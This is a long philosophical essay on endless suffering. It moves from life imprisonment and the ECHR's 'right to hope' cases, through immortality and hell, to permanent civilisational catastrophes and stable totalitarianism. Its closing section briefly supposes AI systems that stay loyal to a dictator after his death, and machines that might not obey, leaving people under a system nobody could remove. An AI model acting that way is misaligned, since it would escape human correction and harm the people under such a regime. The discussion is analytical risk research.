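In *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a life sentence is inhuman if the prisoner has no hope of release. Three murderers had complained about their whole-life orders. A minister could release them only in exceptional circumstances, which official policy limited to prisoners who were dying or seriously incapacitated. The court held by sixteen votes to one that these sentences breached the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment. It said a life prisoner must have a prospect of release and a possibility of review, and must know from the start what he has to do to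 be considered for release. Judge Ann Power-Forde called this a "right to hope".

The ruling didn't limit how long a state may hold someone. If a prisoner has a proper review after 25 years and further reviews after that, the state may keep him until he dies as long as he is still dangerous. A whole-life prisoner who dies after five years has spent far less time in prison, but his sentence was inhuman from the day the judge passed it because it had no possible end before his death.

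The court also held that letting a dying prisoner go home or to a hospice doesn't count as a prospect of release. Such a release comes too late to make the suffering temporary.

The court's main reason for requiring a review was that the grounds for keeping someone in prison can change. Without a review, a prisoner can never atone, however much he reforms. The court added that the punishment grows with time, because "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence". These reasons apply to a prisoner with a whole-life order whether he is cheerful or despairing, so the ruling isn't evidence that suffering feels worse when it has no end in prospect.

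In later cases, the court decided what counts as a real prospect of release. In *Murray v. the Netherlands* (2016), it found a violation because a prisoner who could ask for a pardon had never received the psychiatric treatment he needed to have any chance of one. It found another in *T.P. and A.T. v. Hungary* (2016) because the prisoners had to wait forty years for a review. In *Marcello Viola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2019), it objected to a law that generally denied release to mafia prisoners who wouldn't cooperate with the authorities. But in *Hutchinson v. United Kingdom* (2017), it accepted whole-life orders after English judges had made clear that the minister must release a prisoner whose detention is no longer justified.

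The Hungarian case shows that length still matters indirectly, because a review that comes too late offers the prisoner very little. Suppose a prisoner has forty years to live, and each year is worth −1 if spent in prison and 5 if spent outside.

| Prospect of release | Value of the rest of his life |
|---|---|
| None | −40 |
| Even chance after 25 years | −25 + ½ × 75 − ½ × 15 = 5 |
| Certain after 35 years | −35 + 25 = −10 |

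A life sentence with no prospect of release is worse than death. A 50% chance of release after 25 years makes it better than death, although those 25 years are exactly as bad as they would be without that chance. Certain release after 35 years isn't enough to make it better than death.

### Whether hope makes prison easier to bear

The prospect of release may also change how the years in prison feel. The Appeal's *Incarcerated Californians Express Cautious Optimism About New Clemency Proposal* describes Tien Mo, who was sentenced to life without parole at 20 and applied for clemency in 2017. At 44, she was still waiting for an answer, and her hopes had dwindled until the state proposed a new route to a shorter sentence.

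But hope can make it harder to adapt, as it may have done for the bowel patients waiting for a reversal. Something similar may have happened to people serving "imprisonment for public protection", a sentence that courts in England and Wales imposed from 2005 to 2012. Prisoners served a minimum term, sometimes under two years, and then stayed in custody until a parole board judged them safe to release. Many were still in prison a decade later.

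These prisoners had regular reviews, and so the prospect of release that *Vinter* requires, but they had no end date. In 2016 the Prison Reform Trust, a British charity, reported 550 incidents of self-harm a year for every 1,000 of them, compared with 324 for prisoners with fixed terms. The rate among life prisoners was less than half as high as theirs, although life prisoners usually serve longer and also don't know when they will get out, so neither length nor uncertainty alone can explain the difference. Perhaps a tenth year in prison was harder to accept for people who had expected to serve two than for people who had expected fifteen. They also had reason to feel cheated, since Parliament had abolished the sentence without releasing them, and many were mentally ill to begin with.

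### How long-term prisoners adapt

The criminologists Ben Crewe, Susie Hulley and Serena Wright studied people in England and Wales who had received life sentences at 25 or younger, with at least 15 years to serve before they could apply for parole. They surveyed more than 300 prisoners and interviewed 147, some just beginning their sentences and others near or past their minimum term.

New prisoners described shock, anger and denial, and many couldn't imagine serving a sentence nearly as long as they had been alive. Prisoners further into their sentences reported less severe problems. Many had stopped fighting the sentence and were using the time to study, practise a religion or come to terms with what they had done. Crewe, Hulley and Wright compared the change to swimming with the tide instead of against it.

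This supports Beccaria's claim that convicts find resources and consolations unknown to onlookers. It also suggests that a prisoner who asks for death in the first year is judging the whole sentence by its worst part. Rountree notes that suicide in custody is strongly associated with the earliest stages of custody.

There are two reasons for caution. The study mostly compared different people at different stages, so those in the later groups may have coped better from the beginning. These prisoners also had a minimum term to work towards. Someone with no prospect of release can still study, but not to prepare for life outside, which gave many of these prisoners a purpose.

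Prisoners may even become attached to places that outsiders think intolerable. When California planned to close San Quentin's death row and move people to other prisons, one mother said her son hated the idea. The president of a campaign group, quoted in Death Penalty Focus' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom to Close Death Row*, explained that some prisoners had lived in the same single cell for decades and had no other home. Their attachment shows that they had adapted, but not that their lives were good, since a person can dread losing a cell mainly because the next one may be worse.

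Adapting to prison also doesn't restore what a prisoner has lost. In the English study, the most severe problems included missing other people and feeling that the best years of life were slipping away. A prisoner may get used to the noise and the food and still be right that he has lost the chance to raise his children, a loss that grows with every year he serves.

### Solitary confinement

Solitary confinement makes adaptation much harder because it removes most of what people use to adapt. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a high-security prison in California. 91% reported anxiety, 77% reported chronic depression, and 70% said they felt close to a breakdown. But Haney had no comparison group in the same prison, and some of the prisoners may have been unwell before they arrived.

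In Colorado, Maureen O'Keefe and her colleagues gave prisoners regular psychological tests for a year and found that those in isolation didn't deteriorate more than a comparison group outside it. Critics replied that some of the comparison group had also spent time in isolation, and that prisoners may hide their distress on questionnaires from officials. Even if the finding is correct, it covers only one year, so it doesn't show what ten or forty years of isolation would do.

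Albert Woodfox was one of the two Louisiana men whose forty years in isolation Méndez mentioned. He left prison in 2016 and wrote a memoir about how he had survived by reading, keeping to a strict routine and talking to the men in nearby cells. His case proves that someone can come through decades of isolation with his mind intact, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is, because the people whom isolation destroys don't write memoirs.

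### Where prison differs from illness

An early preference for death is unreliable in prison for some of the same reasons as in illness, but prisoners usually keep more of what makes life good. Most can still talk, read, work and see their families, and they aren't in constant pain. Rountree cites a study of people whose fathers were on death row, some of whom said their fathers had helped raise them from there by giving advice and telling them to stay in school and away from crime. A severe illness can leave a person with none of these things. Mill's assumption that a life prisoner loses everything that makes life valuable therefore describes the harshest prisons he could imagine, not life imprisonment in general.

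Other people can also reverse a prisoner's sentence, unlike an incurable disease. Mill admitted that the best argument against execution is that no one can correct it if the prisoner turns out to be innocent. A life sentence leaves time to correct such a mistake, and for policy to change. On 5 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that he was commuting the death sentences of all 548 people on the state's death row, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026). Amnesty International USA's *Campaign Update* (2026) reports more narrowly that he would commute the sentences he could and recommend that the state's supreme court review the rest. Few of these prisoners could have predicted this when they were sentenced, and any who had given up their appeals because they thought their future was fixed would have been wrong.

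Even if a sentence is worse than death for the person serving it, death is rarely the only way to end the suffering. A patient's suffering may have no other remedy, but a prisoner's nearly always does, because the state could improve the conditions, treat the illness or grant a review. If the state offers him death instead, it is offering an escape from harm it could stop causing. Van Den Bleeken's doctors would have ended a life that Belgium had made worse by refusing him treatment.

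This doesn't settle what to do if the state won't change anything. A prisoner in permanent isolation may be right that death would be better for him than the years he will actually have, even though he should never have had to compare them. American law makes it easy for him to act on that judgment if he is on death row, where a court need only find him competent, and almost impossible if he is serving life. Nicklinson, who had committed no crime, could not get the help in dying that a death row prisoner in Texas can get by dropping his appeals.

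## Endless life and eternal punishment, where death gives no escape

A prisoner serving a life sentence, whom nobody will release or help to die, still knows that he will die one day. Philosophers have imagined people who never die, and theologians have argued for much longer about a hell whose inhabitants cannot die.

### Williams and Fischer on living for ever

The best-known modern argument against endless life is in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams about a play by Karel Čapek. The heroine, Elina Makropulos, took an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. She is healthy but bored with everything, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

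He distinguished two kinds of desire. We have conditional desires only on the assumption that we'll be alive, as when we want food. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see our children grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy every categorical desire she has or lose interest in it.
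2. She will then either be unbearably bored or have developed completely new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to go on. If her desires are completely new, her present self has no reason to want that future.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer rejected the first premise in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney just to overcome a fear of heights may never want to climb another mountain. But people want other pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, again after a while. Fischer also objected that Williams wrote as if an endless life had to consist of one activity that was always absorbing. No ordinary life meets that standard, and we think many lives are worth living despite long periods of boredom or pain.

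Shelly Kagan, whom Pereira and Timmerman quote, thinks that even great art would stop engaging us once we had seen billions of examples. Nobody has lived long enough to test this. The third premise is easier to criticise, because it seems to imply that small children have no good reason to want to grow up. David Benatar points out that they do have good reason, even though they have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults.

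In *Life Is Good*, a later essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer argued that an endless life might be worth choosing even without any projects. A passenger may be bored on a long flight without wanting the plane to explode. This is a good reply if mild pleasures keep life above the zero level. Fischer accepted that a person could become so bored that she enjoyed nothing, and that her life would then not be worth choosing. This possibility matters more if she can't die.

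### A life that need not end and a life that cannot be ended

Elina could die by refusing the elixir. In *Living in the Shadow of Death*, Rebello (2019) distinguishes "immortability", the condition of someone who could live for ever but can also die, from "absolute immortality", which makes death impossible. He discusses Samantha Brennan's objection that immortal people would lose the freedom to end their lives, and David Beglin's that they would risk a miserable fate with no escape. Both objections count only against absolute immortality, because a person with immortability can choose to die if things go badly. Rebello concedes that this choice might be more agonising than it is for us, since that person would be giving up so much more.

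The difference also affects a popular argument for immortality. Thomas Nagel wrote that, given a choice between living another week and dying in five minutes, he would always choose the week, and he concluded that he would be glad to live for ever. Fischer calls choosing another week every Monday "equivalent to choosing to live forever". But someone who chooses every Monday can stop when her answer changes, whereas choosing once for all time requires her to predict her answer for every future Monday. Nagel's argument therefore supports immortality that one can end much better than it supports absolute immortality.

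Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, thinks a person should permanently give up her mortality only if she can't seriously imagine becoming bored, because a mistake would last for ever. Knowing that some immortals would escape boredom isn't enough to justify the choice. Gorman similarly concludes that some people might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

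A bored immortal might escape into a permanent coma. Beglin replies that anyone who needs this reassurance has admitted that giving up mortality is risky. But someone who cares only about experience and could enter such a coma at will would not really be trapped.

Pereira and Timmerman object that refusing immortality is just as risky, because it could mean missing infinite goodness. Someone offered immortability doesn't have to choose between these risks. For absolute immortality, though, their objection requires a way to weigh an endless good against an endless evil.

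### Whether the damned would choose to exist

Augustine claimed in *The City of God* that even the most wretched people, if offered a choice between endless life in the same misery and immediate annihilation, would "joyfully, nay exultantly" choose to exist. As evidence, he said that miserable people fear death and beg to live a little longer, and that all animals, down to the smallest worms, try to avoid dying.

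But as with Nagel's weeks, wanting to live a little longer isn't the same as wanting to live for ever. The people Augustine had in mind were destitute, but their lives may still have been above the zero level. Animals' efforts to stay alive, like the injured dog's, may be only instinct. The comparison with hell is also weaker because, according to a later book of *The City of God*, pain on earth ends when the body recovers or when death takes away all feeling, while in hell both the pain and the person who feels it last.

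Thomas Aquinas answered Augustine in *The will and intellect of the damned*, question 98 of the Supplement to his *Summa Theologica*, which editors compiled from one of his earlier commentaries. He agreed that non-existence is never desirable in itself, since it contains nothing good, but argued that it can be desirable as relief from misery, because "to lack an evil is a kind of good". The damned could therefore reasonably prefer not to exist. Some people welcome death to escape the lesser miseries of this life, so the damned have even more reason to want it.

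Augustine also argued that nobody can choose non-existence as the better option, because it is nothing. Pavelich's objection to comparing life with non-existence is similar, and Aquinas's answer resembles the whole-life comparison. Aquinas's is the better argument, unless existence has a value that no amount of suffering can cancel.

### Eternal torment or annihilation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four main Christian views of hell. On the traditional view, the damned suffer consciously for ever as punishment for sin. Annihilationists believe the damned eventually cease to exist. Defenders of the free will view see hell as a way of respecting the choice of people who don't want to be with God, and universalists think nobody stays in hell for ever. In a lecture published by Biblical eLearning, the philosopher James Spiegel says most Christian theologians have held the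 traditional view, and discusses an attack on it by the philosopher David Lewis.

The main moral objection to the traditional view is about proportion:

1. All the wrongs that a person commits in one lifetime are only finitely bad.
2. A just punishment is in proportion to the wrong.
3. Endless torment is infinitely bad.
4. So endless torment is never a just punishment for what a person did in life.

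Aquinas gave several replies in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*. One is that courts don't measure a punishment by how long the crime took. They may execute a person, or banish him forever, for something he did in minutes. This is true, but the second premise is about how bad the crime was, not how long it took. Execution and banishment also can take from a criminal only the rest of a human life.

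Aquinas also argued that someone who prefers a passing pleasure to eternal happiness would have enjoyed that pleasure for ever if he could, so God may punish him as if he had sinned for ever. This argument is hard to accept because it justifies punishing people for sins they never had time to commit. Many people regret within a few years what they once wanted badly, and some sinners would presumably have repented if they had lived longer.

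Another defence rejects the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*, defenders of the traditional view argue that the punishment people deserve depends partly on the status of whoever they wronged. If God is infinitely great, a sin against God might be infinitely bad. But a petty theft and a massacre are both sins against God, so both would deserve endless punishment. God could punish the murderer more intensely, but then the defender has to explain why the seriousness of a crime should affect only the intensity of its punishment and not the length.

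Some defenders say instead that the damned go on sinning in hell and so keep deserving more punishment. Aquinas could not have used this reply, because he thought that the will of the damned stays evil but that they can no longer deserve further punishment after the last judgment.

The free will view avoids the problem of proportion, since it doesn't treat hell as a punishment. It is most convincing if the damned can change their minds and leave, so that their suffering could end, even if it never does. Otherwise, a choice they made once has trapped them forever, which is the risk Beglin warns against in choosing immortality.

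Whether annihilation would be a mercy or a graver punishment than hell depends partly on what the damned would prefer. Aquinas thought they would prefer annihilation, and if he was right, God would be doing them a kindness by ending their existence. Augustine thought they would dread it more than hell. The philosopher Eleonore Stump has defended eternal hell by arguing that existence is good and that God therefore has a reason not to destroy the damned.

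How bad annihilation is depends on the alternative. It spares a person endless suffering compared with eternal torment, but deprives them of an endless good life compared with heaven, so the argument about proportion seems to count against annihilation too. Annihilationists can reply that God owes nobody eternal life. Many of them believe that human beings aren't naturally immortal and live for ever only if God grants it. If so, God withholds a gift from the damned, which is easier to justify than tormenting them. Annihilationists can also accept that the damned first suffer for a limited time, in proportion to what they did.

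### What endless suffering adds up to

The third premise, that endless torment is infinitely bad, is true on the additive view if the torment never gets milder. Suffering that stays at 1 unit a year adds up to 100 units after a century and a million after a million years, and the total eventually passes any number we choose.

But if the suffering fades fast enough, it can go on for ever and still have a finite total. Suppose it starts at 1 unit a year and falls by 5% a year. The total is

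S = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …

The terms after the first add up to 0.95 times the total, S, so S = 1 + 0.95S, which gives S = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. This endless suffering is as bad as twenty years at a constant 1 unit a year, and twenty-one such years would be worse.

The last column of the table shows suffering that fades more slowly, with 1 unit in the first year, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on.

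| Total after | Constant at 1 | Falls by 5% a year | Falls to ½, ⅓, ¼ … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 years | 100 | 19.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 million years | 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 14.4 |
| No end | No limit | 20 | No limit |

For millions of years the slowly fading suffering has the smallest total. It passes 20 only after about 272 million years, but it grows without limit. Suffering that fades towards nothing can therefore still have an infinite total if it fades too slowly. Getting used to a pain doesn't make the total finite either if the pain levels off above zero, since even 0.01 units a year adds another unit every century.

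A hell whose torments fell by 5% a year could last forever and still be in proportion to a finite wrong, because the total suffering would be finite. Few defenders of eternal torment have had such a hell in mind. Aquinas thought that the misery of the damned would be complete, lacking nothing that could add to their sorrow.

### Ranking one endless suffering against another

Suppose one person suffers 1 unit a year forever and another suffers 10. Both totals are infinite. The second person reaches any given total ten times sooner, but the first eventually reaches it too. If we compared only the totals, an endless headache would be as bad as endless agony. A thousand years of relief from endless agony would also be worth nothing, since the total would still be infinite.

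Economists who study plans with no final date avoid this problem by comparing running totals. Under their overtaking criterion, one endless suffering is worse than another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher. After n years, the person with the headache has suffered n units and the person in agony 10n, so the agony is worse. The criterion also correctly values a thousand years of relief from the agony at 10,000 units, because the running total is that much lower at every later date.

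The rule can't rank every pair. Suppose two people take turns suffering at the same intensity, and each turn lasts twice as long as the one before. The first suffers for one year, the second for two, the first for four, the second for eight, and so on. Each person's total suffering keeps overtaking the other's, so the rule can't rank them.

Comparing running totals also helps with the gamble on immortality. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of enjoying endless life, at 1 unit of good a year, and a 10% chance of endless misery, at −20 a year. The ordinary expected value is undefined because it adds an infinite good to an infinite evil. But the expected running total changes by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 units each year, so the gamble looks worse the longer it runs. If she can instead die after one year of misery, the bad outcome subtracts an average of 2 units only once, while the good one still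 adds an average of 0.9 every year, so the expected total is positive from the third year onwards.

With these numbers, absolute immortality is not worth the risk, as Beglin holds, but immortability is well worth having. If the misery were only −5 a year, the average would be 0.4 and absolute immortality would also be worth the risk, as Pereira and Timmerman think it could be.

### Whether a finite mind could experience endlessness

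However long endless suffering has lasted, the sufferer has been through only a finite amount of it, so nobody could ever look back on an eternity of suffering. A finite mind can still believe that its suffering will never stop, and that belief can be false. Someone who wrongly believed for an hour that she was in an eternal hell might feel exactly what a damned soul would feel in its first hour, but the damned soul is worse off because of the hours that follow.

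A sufferer with a finite memory would also lose track of the past. A mind that could store only thirty digits for counting the years would run out of numbers after 10³⁰ years. A mind with a finite number of possible states must eventually return to an earlier state. If nothing around it changes and each state determines the next, it will then repeat the same experiences for ever without noticing.

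Pereira and Timmerman describe a similar idea about boredom. Christopher Belshaw argued that forgetting could keep an endless life interesting, since nobody is bored by a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* if they have forgotten the other nineteen. Roy Perrett found the prospect of such a life "nauseating". Forgetting would help less with pain. It could spare the sufferer bad memories and some of her weariness, but a burn would still hurt. It might even undo some of her adaptation, so that each century was as bad as the first. (Aquinas denied that the damned would forget anything. He thought that time causes forgetting only through change, and that the heavens would stop moving after the last judgment.)

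Michael Cholbi has suggested that if good things lose their appeal in an endless life, bad things may also come to trouble us less. This is plausible for disappointment or embarrassment, but severe pain seems much harder to get used to. Someone might claim instead that an exact repetition of an earlier experience adds nothing to the total amount of suffering. A mind with finitely many possible experiences could then suffer only a finite amount. But a patient facing a painful operation exactly like one she has completely forgotten has as much reason to want an anaesthetic as she had the first time.

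Rebello points out that the universe will probably become unable to support life. If so, even technologies that prevented death could make suffering very long but not endless, and its total would still be finite. Suffering at a constant 1 unit a year for 10⁵⁰ years adds up to 10⁵⁰ units, which on the additive view is as bad as one such year for each of 10⁵⁰ people. Unless the suffering crosses a lexical threshold, a large enough amount of some other harm could be worse.

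The difference matters most when the suffering is unlikely. A one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of those 10⁵⁰ years has an expected badness of 1 unit, the same as one certain year. Any chance of endless constant suffering has infinite expected badness and outweighs every finite harm. Anyone who treats very long suffering as endless will therefore think the slightest chance of it matters more than any number of certain deaths.

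## Catastrophes a civilisation can recover from and those it cannot

A civilisation can outlast everyone who lives in it, so it can recover from a disaster that killed millions of its people. A disaster can also last thousands of years without anyone suffering it for longer than a lifetime. Length and recovery therefore mean something different for a civilisation than for a patient or a prisoner.

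### Bostrom's two grids

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and intensity, meaning whether the harm is endurable or terminal.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential catastrophe |

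Bostrom classed death and lifetime imprisonment as terminal harms to a person, and genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal harms to a people. An existential catastrophe is a terminal harm on a global scale, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

Endurable catastrophes can be much worse than a thinner ozone layer. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons, a worldwide dark age that eventually passes, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, all of which humanity could recover from. He added that such an empire could be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted. The same catastrophe can therefore be endurable or terminal, depending on whose future we are judging.

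This grid has no separate category for time. Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* added two wider scopes, "trans-generational" for harms that affect many generations and "pan-generational" for those that affect all or almost all future ones. It also renamed intensity "severity", whose levels were now imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and an existential risk is both crushing and pan-generational. The ten-year empire fits the new grid better, because we can call it crushing for its victims and still say that it does not affect most future generations.

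Bostrom added "hellish" in brackets after "crushing" in his 2013 grid, which allows for fates worse than death. Without this category, the grid, like the first, does not rank death against a lifetime of misery.

### Why permanence is supposed to matter most

The argument for giving priority to permanent catastrophes has three premises:

1. Humanity's future could be very long, and most of the value in its history is probably still to come.
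2. If civilisation recovers from a disaster, most of that future still happens.
3. A permanent catastrophe destroys that future or ruins it.

It follows that a permanent catastrophe is far worse than a temporary one, even if the temporary one is more violent. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of existential risk research, cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose one disaster kills four billion people, after which civilisation recovers completely, and another kills nobody but prevents those 10¹⁶ lives. The second prevents 2.5 million times as many lives as the first ends. Lowering the second disaster's probability by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than preventing the first altogether.

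The calculation counts people who are never born as losses, but many philosophers don't. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp discuss, thinks human extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from existing. On her view, the loss of the 10¹⁶ lives in the calculation is not a further reason to prevent extinction.

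A permanent tyranny is different because its future victims would exist. We need only accept that their suffering counts as much as ours to conclude that it is worse than a short tyranny. This version of the argument is harder to reject, but it gives a much smaller ratio. If the population stays the same, a thousand years of tyranny contain a hundred times as much suffering as ten years, not millions of times as much.

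The second premise is also open to doubt, because people might recover their technology and population and still build a worse society than the one they lost. If humanity would otherwise have a million good years, it would lose only 0.1% of them to a thousand-year dark age, but this assumes that the years afterwards are as good as they would have been. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the wars and plagues of the past had not determined the long-term fate of our species. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody knows whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course, and that people who struggle to forecast economic growth a year ahead shouldn't be confident about it.

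Another difficulty, which Bostrom himself raised, is that many people alive today want very much not to die. If a good future has to include them, then any delay long enough for almost all of them to die would be a permanent loss. Bostrom left open whether such a delay should count as one.

### Dystopias with and without suffering

A catastrophe can be permanent without killing anyone. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans and a world without civilisation from an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord divides dystopias into three kinds by how many of the inhabitants want them, according to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias.

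| Kind | Who wants it | Example | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Some | The police state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Severe |
| Undesired | Nobody | Everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because everyone else would unite to kill anyone who stopped | Severe |
| Desired | Most | Machines run a rich and complex society and insist that their lives are worth living, but feel nothing | None |

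In the undesired dystopia, each person keeps the rules out of fear of the others, so the system could last even though everybody hates it and there is no tyrant enforcing it.

By the argument about permanence, all three are existential catastrophes because each loses most of the value the future could have had, but they would be very different to live through. On many views, the society of unfeeling machines would be a disaster because it contains nobody whose life could go well. Nobody's life could go badly either, so someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not regret it much. Calling a future a "dystopia" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in it is suffering. The EA Forum entry adds that a classical utilitarian might even call it a dystopia if everyone lived for ever as well as the most privileged people do today, because so much more happiness would have been possible.

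### A tyranny's thousand years and a victim's fifty

Suppose a tyranny rules a billion people at a time for a thousand years, and each person lives for fifty years. Twenty billion people spend their whole lives under it, but none for more than fifty years. If it had fallen after the first fifty years, it would have had one billion victims. The other 950 years add nineteen billion victims but don't prolong the suffering of the first billion.

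Much of what makes suffering worse for a person as it goes on therefore doesn't apply to suffering spread over many generations. Nobody passes their maximal endurable time just because a regime is centuries old, and a woman born in its 900th year isn't worn out by the years before her birth. She may even mind some things less than her ancestors did, since people who never had a free press can't miss it the way people who lost one do, although hunger and beatings will hurt her just as much.

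A civilisation's recovery also differs from a person's. In the earlier example, the woman who was ill for five years and healthy for the next twenty had the good years herself, so they could make up for her illness. When a tyranny falls, most of the good years that follow go to people other than those who suffered under it. Saying that the good years outweigh the bad ones then means weighing one person's happiness against another's suffering. Many people accept such trade-offs within a single life but reject them between people, as Ohlsson did when the suffering is unbearable.

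If every life is equally long and equally bad, a tyranny that rules a billion people at a time for a thousand years has as many victims, and causes as much suffering, as one that rules ten billion at a time for a hundred years. Anyone who thinks the longer tyranny is worse therefore needs a reason other than the number of victims or the amount of suffering.

One possible reason is despair. Parents who expect their grandchildren to live under the same regime may suffer more than parents who expect it to fall. But then their lives aren't equally bad, and we can count the difference as greater intensity. The longer tyranny might also destroy the knowledge and institutions that people would need to recover, but that harm falls on those who live afterwards, and we can count them as further victims.

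A third reason is that humanity's history might matter apart from the lives in it. A thousand years without science, art or moral progress could be a loss even if nobody felt it, much as a ruined career can be a loss beyond any pain it causes. Only this reason makes the length of a tyranny matter in itself, since otherwise a longer tyranny is worse only because it has more victims.

A regime can last longer than any one prisoner's suffering, but this difference would disappear if people lived much longer. A technology that kept a dictator alive for a thousand years could keep his prisoners alive too, and each of them might then suffer for as long as the regime lasted.

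### How tyrannies have ended

None of this matters much if no tyranny could last. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian regime could. Such regimes try to control nearly every part of life to remake the people they rule, and they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the rest of us were lucky.

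He thinks it was mostly luck. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only because other countries destroyed it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their governments were most secure while they were starving millions of people. Their successors changed the Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev began reforms that he lost control of.

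Caplan explains their moderation largely by the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can keep its future leaders loyal by isolating the country, as North Korea has done, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world and may become too weak to defend itself against rivals.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thought a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's novel, would be nearly as stable.

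This is a good explanation of why regimes lasted decades instead of centuries, but it rests on very few cases. Caplan admits that the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present division into states does. When Caplan summarised the chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader added that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers. Orwell thought such enemies help keep a regime's supporters fervent, so a world government might lack something past tyrannies relied on.

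Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a 20% chance in that time, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed 5%. A writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy shared his worry, but thought that even under a world government the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two was far below 50%. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used a very simple calculation to put the chance that a totalitarian regime would entrench itself for good at less than 1%. All of these figures are guesses, as Caplan says of his own.

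There is also a large difference between a thousand years and for ever. If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, that chance must be about 1 in 1,400 for it to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, and about 1 in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of lasting a million. The history of real regimes is far too short to show that either is possible. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but a regime with a 1% risk of falling each year would survive that long almost half the time, and would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching a thousand years.

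By Bostrom's definition, humanity would have recovered even from a tyranny that fell after a thousand years. Caplan's estimate is therefore mostly of an extremely long disaster, and only partly of a permanent one.

### Whether AI could remove these endings

For a regime to become permanent, its yearly risk of falling has to drop almost to zero. 80,000 Hours describes how artificial intelligence might help a dictator guard against each of the things that have brought regimes down. For each one, the last column gives a reason to doubt that this help would work.

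| What ends regimes | How AI might prevent it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by other states | One state gets far ahead in AI and can defeat or threaten all the others | Rivals may copy the breakthrough before that state can use it |
| Resistance at home | Automated surveillance finds opponents, and automated weapons don't refuse orders | New technology can also help opponents share information |
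| A successor who loosens control | An AI system goes on pursuing the dictator's goals after he dies | The system may not do what he wanted |

Caplan doubted that surveillance would make much difference, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the later Soviet Union in fear. He thought the real danger to such a regime was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the ruling party. That makes the third row the most important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that no ruler can be sure human supporters will stay loyal, but that it would be much easier to make AI systems that did.

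A regime with such systems might also need its people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even self-serving states have had to take some account of the people they depended on. Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to follow orders, and both can refuse. If machines did this work, a state could ignore what people wanted, or treat them as a nuisance.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that the technology spreads across borders and develops unpredictably, and that secret police can't frighten a machine into obeying. AI would also anger many citizens by putting them out of work.

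Both works predict that governments will need fewer workers, but they disagree about what follows. Angry citizens are much more dangerous to a government that depends on them, or on soldiers who sympathise with them, than to one with obedient machines. The central question is therefore whether the machines would obey. If they didn't, the dictator might fall, but his subjects might then be under the control of a system that nobody could remove.

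*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared existing AI systems that help governments repress people and found the same weaknesses under different kinds of regime, including too much reliance on automation, centralised personal data and gaps in oversight. The systems didn't have to be accurate or advanced to contribute to repression. This is a good reason to think that AI can deepen repression almost anywhere, but not that the repression would last.

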